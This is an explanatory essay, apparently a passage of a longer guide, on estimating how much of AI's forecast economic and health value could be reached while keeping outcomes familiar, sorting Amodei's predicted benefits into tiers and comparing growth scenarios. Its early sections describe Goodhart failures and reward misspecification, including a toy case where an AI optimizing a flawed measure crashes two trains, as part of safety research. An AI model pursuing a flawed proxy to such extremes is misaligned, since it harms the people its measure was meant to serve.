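# Estimating how much of AI's projected value is reachable within familiar conditions

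## What the estimate measures and the terms it uses

The familiar share of AI's projected value is the part that would remain if advanced AI brought about only conditions close to those people have already lived in. Forecasters expect AI to raise incomes, lengthen lives and speed up science. Some of these gains would fit easily into society as it is. A cure for a common cancer, for example, would leave jobs, pensions and families much as they are. Society would have to change much more to accommodate lifespans of three centuries or an economy in which most people live on something other than wages.

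*Familiar conditions* are states of the world similar enough to those people have lived in that people's judgments about them are settled. *New arrangements* are unprecedented social institutions that a benefit would require. Estimating the share of AI's projected value that is reachable within familiar conditions requires deciding which benefits need new arrangements, and then how much the benefits in each group are worth.

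### Why anyone would keep AI to familiar outcomes

Nobody can write down everything people value, so developers train AI on a simpler measure that tracks it, such as people's ratings of the AI's answers. Such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For example, an exam stops tracking what pupils know when teachers teach only the exam. The worrying version for powerful AI is the one *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as extremal, in which strong optimization pushes the world outside the range where the measure tracked the goal. Weak optimization never reaches that region, so the failure may come without warning.

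*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction and can leave them in four states. The people in charge value these states at 0.9 (both trains go straight), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns and loses time) and 0 (both turn and crash). The AI gives the first three states the same values but wrongly gives the crash 1.0.

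If the AI optimizes by a rule from the same paper, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(k × score), where k is the AI's optimizing power. At k = 0 all four states are equally likely and the expected value to people is 0.5. The expected value falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. At k = 50 the trains almost certainly crash, even though the measure is right about three of the four states.

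Cross and colleagues also prove that, in worlds with finitely many states, if people rate no state as perfect, a single wrongly scored state is enough to let a catastrophic measure pass a test of the AI's values. The proof doesn't give the probability that training would produce such a measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is more informative about likelihood. It reports that across a wide range of simulated environments, optimizing a flawed reward usually helped up to a point and then hurt. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors in the measure become more common, further optimization goes from useful to useless to harmful. It is hard to know how large a measure's errors are in states that nobody has seen.

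Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, doubts the assumption behind all this, that people have definite values which the measure misses. People are physical systems, and inferring what a person wants requires first choosing a model of that person. In strange enough states of the world, reasonable models give incompatible answers. Steiner thinks there is no fact about which answer is correct, because the notion of a human preference no longer applies, and therefore wants AI to be conservative about taking the world into such states.

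One reader of Steiner's essay replied that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent things. That seems right, so the definition of familiar conditions depends on settled judgment and not only on precedent. For example, a world without malaria would be new, but almost everyone is sure it would be good.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) offers a rival answer to the same worry. It argues that because advanced AI changes the world in which developers specified its values, those values need continuous revision. The more someone trusts revision to keep up, the less reason they have to limit how much the world changes.

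*Outcome-conservative AI* is AI restricted to bringing about outcomes within familiar conditions, however capable it is. The term covers a class of proposals and does not specify how engineers would enforce the limit, which is a difficult problem. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, reviewed a related family of ideas and found even "low impact" hard to formalize.

Two technical proposals come closest. In one, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) define an AI that maximizes U = u − μR, where u scores its task, R measures how far the world departs from one in which nobody switched the AI on, and μ is the weight on that penalty. They admit that there may be no useful value of μ between those that make the AI do nothing and those that let it have a large effect. They also admit that a single AI of this kind would not aim a laser to deflect an asteroid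 from Earth.

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the actions a person might take by how useful they look and picks one at random from the top fraction. If that fraction is 10%, the expected harm is at most ten times that of acting as the person would. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, acknowledged in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) that avoiding extraordinary strategies reduces "both the benefits and the risks" of smarter-than-human AI.

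Low impact and quantilizing both differ somewhat from keeping outcomes familiar. Wiping out malaria would have an enormous impact, so a low-impact AI wouldn't do it, but an outcome-conservative AI could. A quantilizer limits how odd the AI's actions are, but a long run of ordinary actions can still lead to a very strange outcome. So an estimate of the value lost through low impact or quantilizing can't be used as an estimate of the value lost through outcome conservatism.

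### Three worlds and two formulas

The estimate compares three worlds. In the world with no further AI, systems stay as capable as they are now and the rest of the economy goes on growing. In the familiar world, AI goes on improving but brings about only outcomes within familiar conditions. In the unrestricted world, AI goes on improving, people adopt new arrangements wherever these yield more, and it all goes well. Writing "none", "familiar" and "unrestricted" for the total value of each world:

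familiar share = (familiar − none) / (unrestricted − none)

opportunity cost = unrestricted − familiar

All three totals have to be in the same unit and cover the same people over the same years.

Take a toy country and, for the moment, let income stand for value.

| World | Income per person per year | Gain over no further AI |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | $50,000 | – |
| AI kept to familiar outcomes | $100,000 | $50,000 |
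| Unrestricted AI that goes well | $250,000 | $200,000 |

The familiar share is 50,000 / 200,000, or 25%. The opportunity cost is $150,000 per person per year.

The familiar share excludes the $50,000 people would have had without further AI, so dividing 100,000 by 250,000 to get 40% is a common mistake. If ordinary growth would have raised income to $75,000 without better AI, the familiar share drops to 25,000 / 175,000, or about 14%. The opportunity cost stays at $150,000 because its formula does not include "none". Analysts who agree on the opportunity cost can therefore publish very different shares if they assume different incomes without further AI.

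The familiar share and the cost both depend on the forecast for the unrestricted world. Doubling that forecast to $500,000 lowers the share to 11% and raises the cost to $400,000, even though nothing about the familiar world has changed. A low familiar share can therefore mean that familiar conditions offer little value, or only that the forecaster was very optimistic about the unrestricted world.

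The condition "that goes well" means the share cannot exceed 100%, because an unrestricted AI that goes well could always choose the familiar outcomes and so produce a world at least as good as the familiar one. The condition also leaves danger out of the formulas, to be considered afterwards through the *break-even risk*, which is the probability of catastrophe in the unrestricted case at which restricted and unrestricted AI are equally good.

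### Outcomes, autonomy and timing

People who argue about "limiting AI" often have different limits in mind, and an estimate of what is lost under one limit can't be used for another. A limit can restrict outcomes (the state the world ends up in), autonomy (how much the AI does without a person deciding), or timing (when new capabilities arrive).

An AI could run a malaria campaign for two years with no human approving its steps, planning the spraying, ordering the drugs and rerouting supplies when a road floods. It would be almost fully autonomous, but the outcome would be very familiar. Another AI might only answer questions, and biologists might use its answers over a decade to develop a treatment that lets people live for 300 years. Humans would make every decision, but the result would upend pensions, inheritance and careers. A rule against autonomous AI would stop the malaria campaign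 and permit the life-extending treatment, while a rule against unfamiliar outcomes would do the reverse.

The AI developer Anthropic provides a real example of a decision about timing. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) frames the issue as how to build AI and not only whether to build it. A waiting period like this doesn't rule out any outcome, because a treatment for ageing would be just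 as disruptive if it arrived two weeks late.

In the toy country, a 14-day wait costs much less than keeping outcomes familiar. If the wait postponed the whole unrestricted world by 14 days, each person would lose 14/365 of a $200,000 gain, about $7,700, once. Keeping outcomes familiar costs each person $150,000 every year the restriction lasts. Repeated waits add up, and Amodei said the delay could grow, but it would take about 20 waits of that length to match one year of the outcome restriction.

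A cap on capability also differs from outcome-conservative AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman added, in a statement quoted by Landymore, that the limits "can increase over time". A cap that keeps rising is more like a delay than a permanent loss. It also doesn't restrict what a model under the cap may be used for, whereas outcome-conservative AI may have any level of capability.

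### The economic vocabulary

*Gross domestic product* (GDP) is the market value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. *Consumption* is the part that households use, such as food, rent, haircuts and medical care. The difference matters for AI because spending in a boom can go largely into equipment. If the people of the toy country earn $100,000 each and put $30,000 of it into data centres and power stations, they have $70,000 each to live on for now. *Productivity* usually means output per hour of work. If it doubles and everyone works half as long, GDP stays the same, but people have far more free time, which GDP does not count.

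GDP misses other things too. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that the price of an abundant digital good can approach zero while its benefit is immense, and that an economy can produce more while health, trust or people's control over their own lives gets worse. Ruan still uses GDP, prices and productivity as partial signals of how well people are doing. That is sensible here, but the signals become less reliable the more an AI forecast departs from today's economy.

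Economists use *utility* to mean a number for how good a person's situation is for that person. *Welfare* is utility combined across people, in the simplest case by adding it up. An extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $10,000 than for someone living on $200,000. *Curvature*, written as the parameter gamma, is how quickly the value of extra income falls as income rises. Curvature tends to raise the familiar share, because the familiar world supplies the earlier dollars, which are more valuable.

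*Discounting* means counting later benefits for less than earlier ones, at a yearly *discount rate*. At 3% a year, a benefit worth $100 today counts for about $74 if it arrives in ten years and about $5 in a hundred. Benefits that need new arrangements may well come late, because institutions take time to build, so a high discount rate reduces their value more than that of benefits reachable within familiar conditions.

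A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is a unit of health equal to one year of life in full health. A year in a state that people rate half as good counts as 0.5 QALYs. A drug that gives a patient ten more years at a quality of 0.8 yields 8 QALYs.

The *value of a statistical life* is a way to put a money value on a lower risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that cuts their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average the measure would prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not the price of any particular person. Using it to value an extra two centuries of life applies it to something very different from the choices it is based on.

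### The order of the steps

The analyst first sorts the projected benefits by whether they need new arrangements, because a forecast of total growth does not show how much of the growth depends on them. The analyst then measures each benefit in its own units, such as dollars of consumption or years of life, and converts these to welfare so that they can be added. Next, the analyst combines the benefits into totals for the three worlds and applies the two formulas. Finally, the analyst varies one assumption at a time to see which ones change the result.

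## Sorting benefits by the social arrangements they require

To sort AI's benefits, an analyst first needs a list of them. Each entry should describe a change in people's lives, such as "few people die of cancer", rather than a technology, because one technology can lead to very different outcomes. Gene editing, for example, could cure sickle-cell disease and could also let parents choose a child's height.

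For each benefit, the analyst then asks what people would need besides the technology: who would pay for it, which laws would have to change, and what people would live on. The analyst uses the answers to place the benefit in one of three tiers.

Benefits in *tier 1* need only existing institutions. For example, regulators, hospitals and insurers can handle a better cancer drug the way they handle current ones. Benefits in *tier 2* need a reform, but some society has already made a similar one. For example, longer healthy lives might require people to retire later, and many countries have already raised their pension ages. Benefits in *tier 3* need new arrangements, such as an economy in which most people live without wages.

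A precedent for a social arrangement has to match it in scale. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. That is a precedent for topping up incomes, but it is too small to be one for replacing wages.

Tiers 1 and 2 make up the familiar world, except for benefits that people have no settled judgments about. The tiers concern only institutions, but familiar conditions also depend on such judgments. For example, a pill that made people feel constant awe would need only a pharmacy, but hardly anyone could say with confidence whether such a life would be good.

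### Amodei's forecasts, benefit by benefit

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains a good list of benefits to practise sorting. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, so it corresponds to the unrestricted world. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. Amodei expects biology and medicine to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after such AI arrives, but admits to having no rigorous method for the list of medical advances.

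Amodei doesn't sort the benefits by what they require of society. The tiers below come from applying the questions above to each benefit, and a benefit is listed under two tiers when an analyst could defend either.

| Benefit Amodei forecasts | What it needs beyond the technology | Tier | Reason to doubt the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all natural infectious disease prevented or treated | Campaigns like the one that ended smallpox | 1 | – |
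| Cancer cases and deaths down by 95% or more | Drug approval and insurance | 1 | – |
| Alzheimer's prevented, most other illness treated better | Routine health care | 1 | – |
| Most genetic disease prevented or cured | Rules on embryo screening and gene editing | 1 or 2 | Parents may want to screen for more than disease |
| Control over weight, appearance and reproduction | Rules on access and on choices for children | 2 or 3 | Birth control is a precedent for only part of it |
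| Lifespan of about 150 | New patterns of careers, pensions and inheritance | 3 | The first extra years fit a lower tier |
| Most mental illness cured | Routine health care | 1 | – |
| Less everyday anger, anxiety and distraction | Very little | 1 | – |
| Far more frequent joy, insight and inspiration | Perhaps nothing | 1, but unfamiliar | Some people already have such experiences |
| Half of AI's health gains reach the poorest countries | Larger aid budgets, working clinics | 2 | – |
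| Growth of 20% a year in poor countries | Much better economic policy | 2 or 3 | Precedents stop at about 10% |
| A second Green Revolution in farming | Markets and farm advice | 1 | – |
| Much cheaper action on climate change | Regulation and public investment | 2 | – |
| Fairer courts, with AI assisting judges | New procedures and rights of appeal | 2 or 3 | Depends on how far judges defer to AI |
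| Public services that give people all they are entitled to | Better administration | 1 | – |
| A lasting lead for democracies over autocracies | A coalition that controls the supply of AI | 2 or 3 | Past alliances are only a partial precedent |
| Income for everyone once human work loses its market value | New ownership, taxes or payments | 3 | Temporary support has precedents |
| Meaningful lives without paid work | Other sources of status and company | 2 or 3 | Retired people manage it, but whole societies haven't |

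Ten of the 18 benefits fit familiar conditions however an analyst resolves the doubtful cases. This count is a poor guide to the share of value reachable within those conditions, because the benefits differ enormously in value. Longer lives and much higher incomes could easily be worth more than the other 16 combined.

The tier for Amodei's forecast of 20% annual growth depends on how that growth would be achieved. In the last decades of the 20th century, several East Asian economies grew at about 10% a year, helped by a few well-chosen policies such as support for export industries. Amodei adds another 10 percentage points from the spread of AI-accelerated technology. No economy has sustained 20% growth, but reaching it does not necessarily require new kinds of institutions. The benefit would belong in tier 2 if ordinary firms and ministries could deliver it, and in tier 3 if governments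 had to hand economic policy over to an AI, which Amodei thinks they neither will nor should do.

The social arrangements needed for meaning without work depend on what work gives people. Amodei argues that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy a hard project even if an AI could do it better. Ruan lists other things work provides: structure for people's time, identity, status, skills and bargaining power. A basic income replaces none of these. The experience of retired people gives Amodei's view some support, but they live among people who work and often keep the standing their careers gave them, so they are weak evidence about a society where hardly anyone has had a career.

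### How the forecasts have changed since 2024

Amodei has stood by his medical forecasts and stated them more boldly. In September 2026, he said AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). In November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, he told investors in a video that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness in ten years (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

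Amodei was more careful in his 2024 essay, where he expected some rare cancers to persist and thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. The bolder version comes from a sales pitch, so it deserves extra caution. But Lauterbach's objection is about timing. A cancer cure that takes thirty years needs no more new institutions than one that takes ten, so the objection lowers the benefit's value but doesn't change its tier.

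Amodei's forecasts about work have changed more. In 2024 he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed for some time, since people can still earn a living by specializing in what they do least badly, even if someone else does everything better. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he bet "pretty strongly" against the labour market recovering as it did from earlier technologies. If AIs become thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny costs of dealing with a human could make the trade unprofitable. Amodei now sees progressive taxes and similar measures as ways to buy time before society has to restructure its markets.

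The same essay repeats that growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. *Machines of Loving Grace* called 20% a "dream scenario" for the developing world, whereas the 2026 passage is about the economy in general. So Amodei now expects more growth and less work than he did before, which makes more of the projected income depend on tier 3. The amount depends on the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers.

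In another essay, from June 2026, Amodei wrote that AI could disrupt the labour market more, and for longer, than previous technologies did (as reported by Axios in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He suggested a universal basic income if demand for labour falls more permanently, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to Fortune (2026).

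*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from Amodei's company Anthropic, draws a line close to the one between tiers 2 and 3. In a milder scenario, the priority is to expand unemployment insurance, which many countries already have. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, governments would have to replace the incomes of a large part of the workforce, which Anthropic calls "novel economic territory". Security for people who lose their jobs can therefore fall into tier 2 or tier 3, depending on how many people need it.

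### Familiar to whom

An analyst also has to decide whose experience counts. A strict standard sets the limit at each person's own present life, while a looser one sets it at the best conditions that exist anywhere today. A farmer in Malawi whose income rose to Danish levels would exceed the strict limit but not the looser one.

A lot qualifies under the looser standard. The table compares the world average with some of the best existing conditions, using rounded World Bank figures for income (GDP per person, adjusted for price differences between countries) and United Nations figures for life expectancy, all for 2024.

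| | World average | Best existing conditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $24,000 | $86,000 (United States) | 3.6 times |
| Income per person | $24,000 | $150,000 (Singapore) | 6 times |
| Life expectancy | 73 years | 85 years (Japan) | 12 years |

The American figure is probably the better guide to how people live, because Singapore's GDP includes large profits that belong to foreign companies. The gap is far wider for people in the poorest countries than for the average person. The American Economic Association put Jamaica's 2015 GDP per person at about a tenth of America's and Somalia's at about a hundredth, without adjusting for prices.

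The value of closing the gap can't all be credited to AI, because ordinary growth would close some of it. At 2% a year, the world average would reach today's American level in about 65 years without further AI.

Income gaps between countries also differ from welfare gaps. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2016) measures welfare by combining consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality. A country's score is the fraction of American consumption at which someone who didn't know their place in society would find life in the United States no better than life in that country. In data from around 2005, France's income per person was about 67% of the American level, but its welfare was about 92%, because people there had more leisure, longer lives and less inequality. India's income was about 5.6% of the American level and its welfare about 3.2%, largely because Indians died younger.

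Moving from Indian to American conditions was an 18-fold gain in income but about a 31-fold gain on Jones and Klenow's welfare measure. Looking only at income will therefore underestimate what the looser standard offers to many poor countries. For France, it will overestimate the gain, because most of the income gap with the United States disappears on the welfare measure.

The measure holds mortality at each age fixed and assumes that consumption grows at a common rate, as Jones and Klenow explain in their *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"* (2016). It therefore works well for comparing two settled ways of life but poorly for a country that is changing fast, as a country catching up with the help of AI would be.

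Treating the best existing conditions as familiar for everyone is also a problem because the world as a whole could be unfamiliar even if each person's life was not. Eight billion people living on American incomes would need about 3.6 times today's world output, with consequences for energy, land and the climate that no one has lived through. Rich households also rely on goods and services that poorer people produce cheaply.

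The looser standard still seems the better default. Hundreds of millions of people already live under these conditions, other countries can copy their institutions, and many people from poorer countries go to great lengths to move to places that have them. The strict standard would exclude much of the escape from poverty, which is among the least controversial benefits on Amodei's list. But the choice matters so much that an estimate should give results under both standards.

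Two analysts can agree about everything AI could do and still differ tenfold on the familiar share. In the toy country, people earn $50,000 without further AI and $250,000 with unrestricted AI, a gain of $200,000. If a strict analyst allows familiar income to rise only to $60,000, the familiar share is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5%. If another analyst allows it to rise to Singapore's $150,000, the share is 100,000 / 200,000, or 50%.

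### Barriers to catching up

The looser standard includes these gains, but AI may not be able to deliver them. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* puts GDP per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, a 37.5-fold gap before adjusting for prices. If we ignore population growth, growth of 20% a year would raise the African figure to about $12,400 in ten years, close to China's present level, and to the American figure in about 20 years. At East Asia's 10%, reaching the American figure would take 38 years.

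Some barriers are technical, and AI could lower them. People can catch malaria repeatedly and need treatment each time, so a vaccine that works after one dose would make a campaign against it much simpler. AI could also model epidemics, plan deliveries and advise governments on industrial policy. Cheap technologies may spread without a campaign, as mobile phones did in Africa.

Other barriers are political. Corruption and poverty make each other worse. A minister who profits from a failing state company is unlikely to follow good advice about it, and some people will refuse treatments they distrust. For these reasons, Amodei is less confident about development than about inventing cures. AI could even prevent poor countries from industrializing through exports, as East Asia did, because automated factories elsewhere may leave little demand for what their workers could make.

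These obstacles don't necessarily lower the familiar share. A corrupt ministry would hold back a country in the unrestricted world too, so it would reduce both the familiar gain and the unrestricted gain. The share falls only if unrestricted AI could get around the obstacle through a new arrangement that outcome-conservative AI would have to avoid.

### Benefits that straddle tiers

Some benefits move from one tier to another as they grow. A treatment might at first add five years to life and, after improvements, fifty. If people start work at 20, retire at 65 and die at 80, they work three years for each year of retirement. To keep that ratio with five extra years, they would have to retire at about 69. Denmark's parliament voted in 2025 to raise the retirement age to 70 by 2040, so this is a tier 2 reform. With fifty extra years, they would have to work until after their 102nd birthday.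 No pension system has ever had a retirement age that high, so the improved treatment belongs in a different tier.

The analyst can divide the treatment between tiers, counting five years as familiar and the other 45 as tier 3. If every year has the same value, the familiar world then gets 10% of the benefit. Putting the whole treatment in one tier would be misleading, because the familiar world would get either all of the benefit or none of it.

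Dividing a fifty-year gain in lifespan only makes sense if society could stop at the first five years. It could if the improved version were a separate drug that regulators had to approve. If one injection gave all fifty years, keeping outcomes familiar would mean giving up the injection, and people would lose the first five years too. Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan raises this difficulty because he also hopes each gain will keep people alive long enough to receive the next.

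A reform that makes one benefit achievable within familiar conditions can also depend on another part of the forecast. Amodei expects the finances of pensions and health care to improve greatly as people stay healthy, because there would be more working-age people per retiree. That helps a pension system only if healthy 75-year-olds have jobs. An analyst who also accepts Amodei's later forecasts about work can't treat later retirement as a sufficient reform.

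### Benefits that need each other

Benefits can also raise each other's value, in which case the credit each receives depends on which is counted first. Amodei expects the end of malaria and parasitic worms to make workers much more productive, so some of the resulting income could be counted twice, under health and under growth.

Suppose a poor country has an income of $2,000 per person, and we count only gains in income. Ending malaria would by itself raise income by $200 per person, and handing economic policy to an AI would by itself raise it by $1,000. Doing both would raise it by $1,800, because healthy workers can make fuller use of the new industries. That is $600 more than the two separate gains combined, and this extra $600 requires both changes.

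| Order of counting | Credit to ending malaria (tier 1) | Credit to AI-run policy (tier 3) | Malaria's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria first | $200 | $1,600 | 11% |
| AI-run policy first | $800 | $1,000 | 44% |
| Average of the two orders | $500 | $1,300 | 28% |

The right figure for the familiar share is 11%, though the average may be the fairest way to divide praise between the two projects. Outcome-conservative AI would end malaria but not bring about AI-run policy, so people in the familiar world would gain only $200. The analyst should count the familiar benefits first, as a group, and assign to tier 3 whatever its benefits add to that total.

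Counting in this order can also raise the familiar share. Suppose a vaccine (tier 1) and an unprecedented scheme for redesigning whole ecosystems (tier 3) could each end malaria on its own. Whichever came second would add no further benefit. Outcome-conservative AI could use the vaccine, so the familiar world would get the entire benefit of ending malaria without the ecosystem scheme.

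## How much income growth fits existing arrangements for work and taxes

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). Existing arrangements for wages, taxes and unemployment insurance would easily accommodate growth at the bottom of that range, but they would be unlikely to survive growth at the top, where incomes would multiply within a few years. An analyst therefore has to know why the forecasts differ before estimating how much of the growth fits these arrangements.

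### What separates the forecasts

Forecasts vary widely partly because they multiply moderately different guesses. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu forecast AI's effect on *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied the same formula, a product of four numbers, and got a result ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs.

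| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Other institutions' estimates fall in or near this range. Levy Yeyati (2026) calculates in *Too fast to adjust* that the OECD's forecasts add up to productivity gains of about 4% to 9% over ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise GDP by about 1.5% by 2035.

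People who agree about what AI will be able to do still disagree about its economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists expected the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, a little above most official forecasts. They gave a 14% chance to very rapid progress, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive by 2030. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. AI experts expected 5.3% in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic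 growth and employment* (2026).

Models of explosive growth produce much higher figures because they assume AI can remove the shortage of workers. Normally, a firm that buys more machines without hiring more people gains less from each extra machine. If AI can do the people's work, the firm can expand both together and spend the proceeds on more AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that this could plausibly speed up growth tenfold. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks.

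Sceptics reply that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In their model, output is only about 4% higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026).

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) expect AI's capabilities to explode but still consider growth of 4–5% a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. They argue that double-digit growth requires several things at once. AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy and also speed up research. People have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, firms have to find buyers and invest, and cyberattacks must not destroy much of what AI creates.

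Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about how rich a country will be rather than how fast it will grow. If the toy country starts at $50,000 per person, reaching the familiar world's $100,000 in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and reaching the unrestricted world's $250,000 takes 11.3%. The familiar world is therefore close to Moll and Imas's baseline, while the unrestricted world needs the kind of growth they consider extremely unlikely.

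Some low forecasts already assume that institutions stay as they are. Shenk attributes the OECD's caution to regulation, licensing and liability rules that slow adoption. Such a forecast partly reflects familiar conditions, so an analyst who uses it to estimate AI's value without those conditions will overestimate the share that is reachable within them.

### How Korinek and colleagues model the economy

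Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put modest and extreme views of AI into a single model of the US economy up to 2030. The paper does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. Its publisher, the Anthropic Institute, is tied to an AI developer with a stake in the subject.

The model divides the economy into tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and each task into single instances, such as one review. A worker or a piece of capital (including AI) performs each instance, whichever is cheaper. AI can also help a worker perform it. AI's effect on productivity is then roughly

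productivity gain = 0.6 × reach × use × saving

where 0.6 is the labor share before AI, *reach* is the fraction of tasks AI can affect, *use* is the fraction of their instances in which people actually use it, and *saving* is the fall in cost per instance, in logarithms. In the substantial scenario these come to 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in more capital.

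The *elasticity of substitution* across tasks measures how readily buyers switch towards work that gets cheaper. Korinek and colleagues set it at 0.5. If contract reviews become 10% cheaper relative to other work, firms buy only about 5% more of them relative to other work, so they spend less on them in total. A growing share of spending goes to whatever AI hasn't made cheap, which limits growth in the way Jones and Tonetti describe. The elasticity doesn't explain the gap with the explosive models, because Epoch AI's default setting amounts to a similar value of about 0.6.

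The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62% of them. AI affects only this group, because the model leaves out advances in robotics. As AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers. Wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay off workers, who then have to look for jobs, mostly in other occupations. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the model assumes that searching for a job outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as searching within it in normal times, 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one.

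### Three scenarios for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all labour tasks AI performs or assists | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
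| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Capital income, compared with no AI | – | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

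The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast. The substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023. Korinek and colleagues group the Penn Wharton model with those 2023 forecasts, although its projected gain of 1.5% by 2035 would fit the modest scenario better.

In the extreme scenario GDP is almost a third higher, but workers as a whole earn about what they would have earned without AI, and capital owners receive nearly all of the gain. Labour income also shifts from cognitive workers to other workers. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower and there are 21.5% fewer cognitive jobs, so total pay for cognitive work falls by 31%. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

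Current data can't show which of the three scenarios is under way, because they barely diverge before 2028. Federal Reserve staff found only small effects on jobs and productivity in work they mostly completed in June 2026 (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*), but all three scenarios would produce small effects in 2026.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible, and more than one suspected that the model underestimates AI's effect on technological progress. That effect is tiny in the model even in the extreme scenario.

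### Where existing systems stop being enough

The modest scenario needs no new institutions. In the substantial scenario, the labor share of income falls almost as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980, and some office workers have to change careers. But unemployment stays below 5%, and Korinek and colleagues think the US labor market has handled this much movement between jobs before. Retraining and somewhat larger unemployment benefits would probably be enough, so this growth belongs in tiers 1 and 2.

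The extreme scenario is much harder to fit within existing arrangements. Unemployment would exceed its peak after the 2008 financial crisis, when the yearly rate came close to 10%. Keeping cognitive workers' total income at the level it would have reached without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers of that size in response to a technology. American factory workers displaced by Chinese imports mostly weren't compensated on anything like the scale of their losses.

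For 2030, it seems better to count that transfer as a new arrangement, though this is a judgment. Two existing programmes already move that much money every year, but they serve mainly retired people and took decades to grow, whereas this one would have to support people of working age within about four years. An analyst could still call it a tier 2 reform because of those programmes, and that view would be easier to defend if the transfer grew over twenty years.

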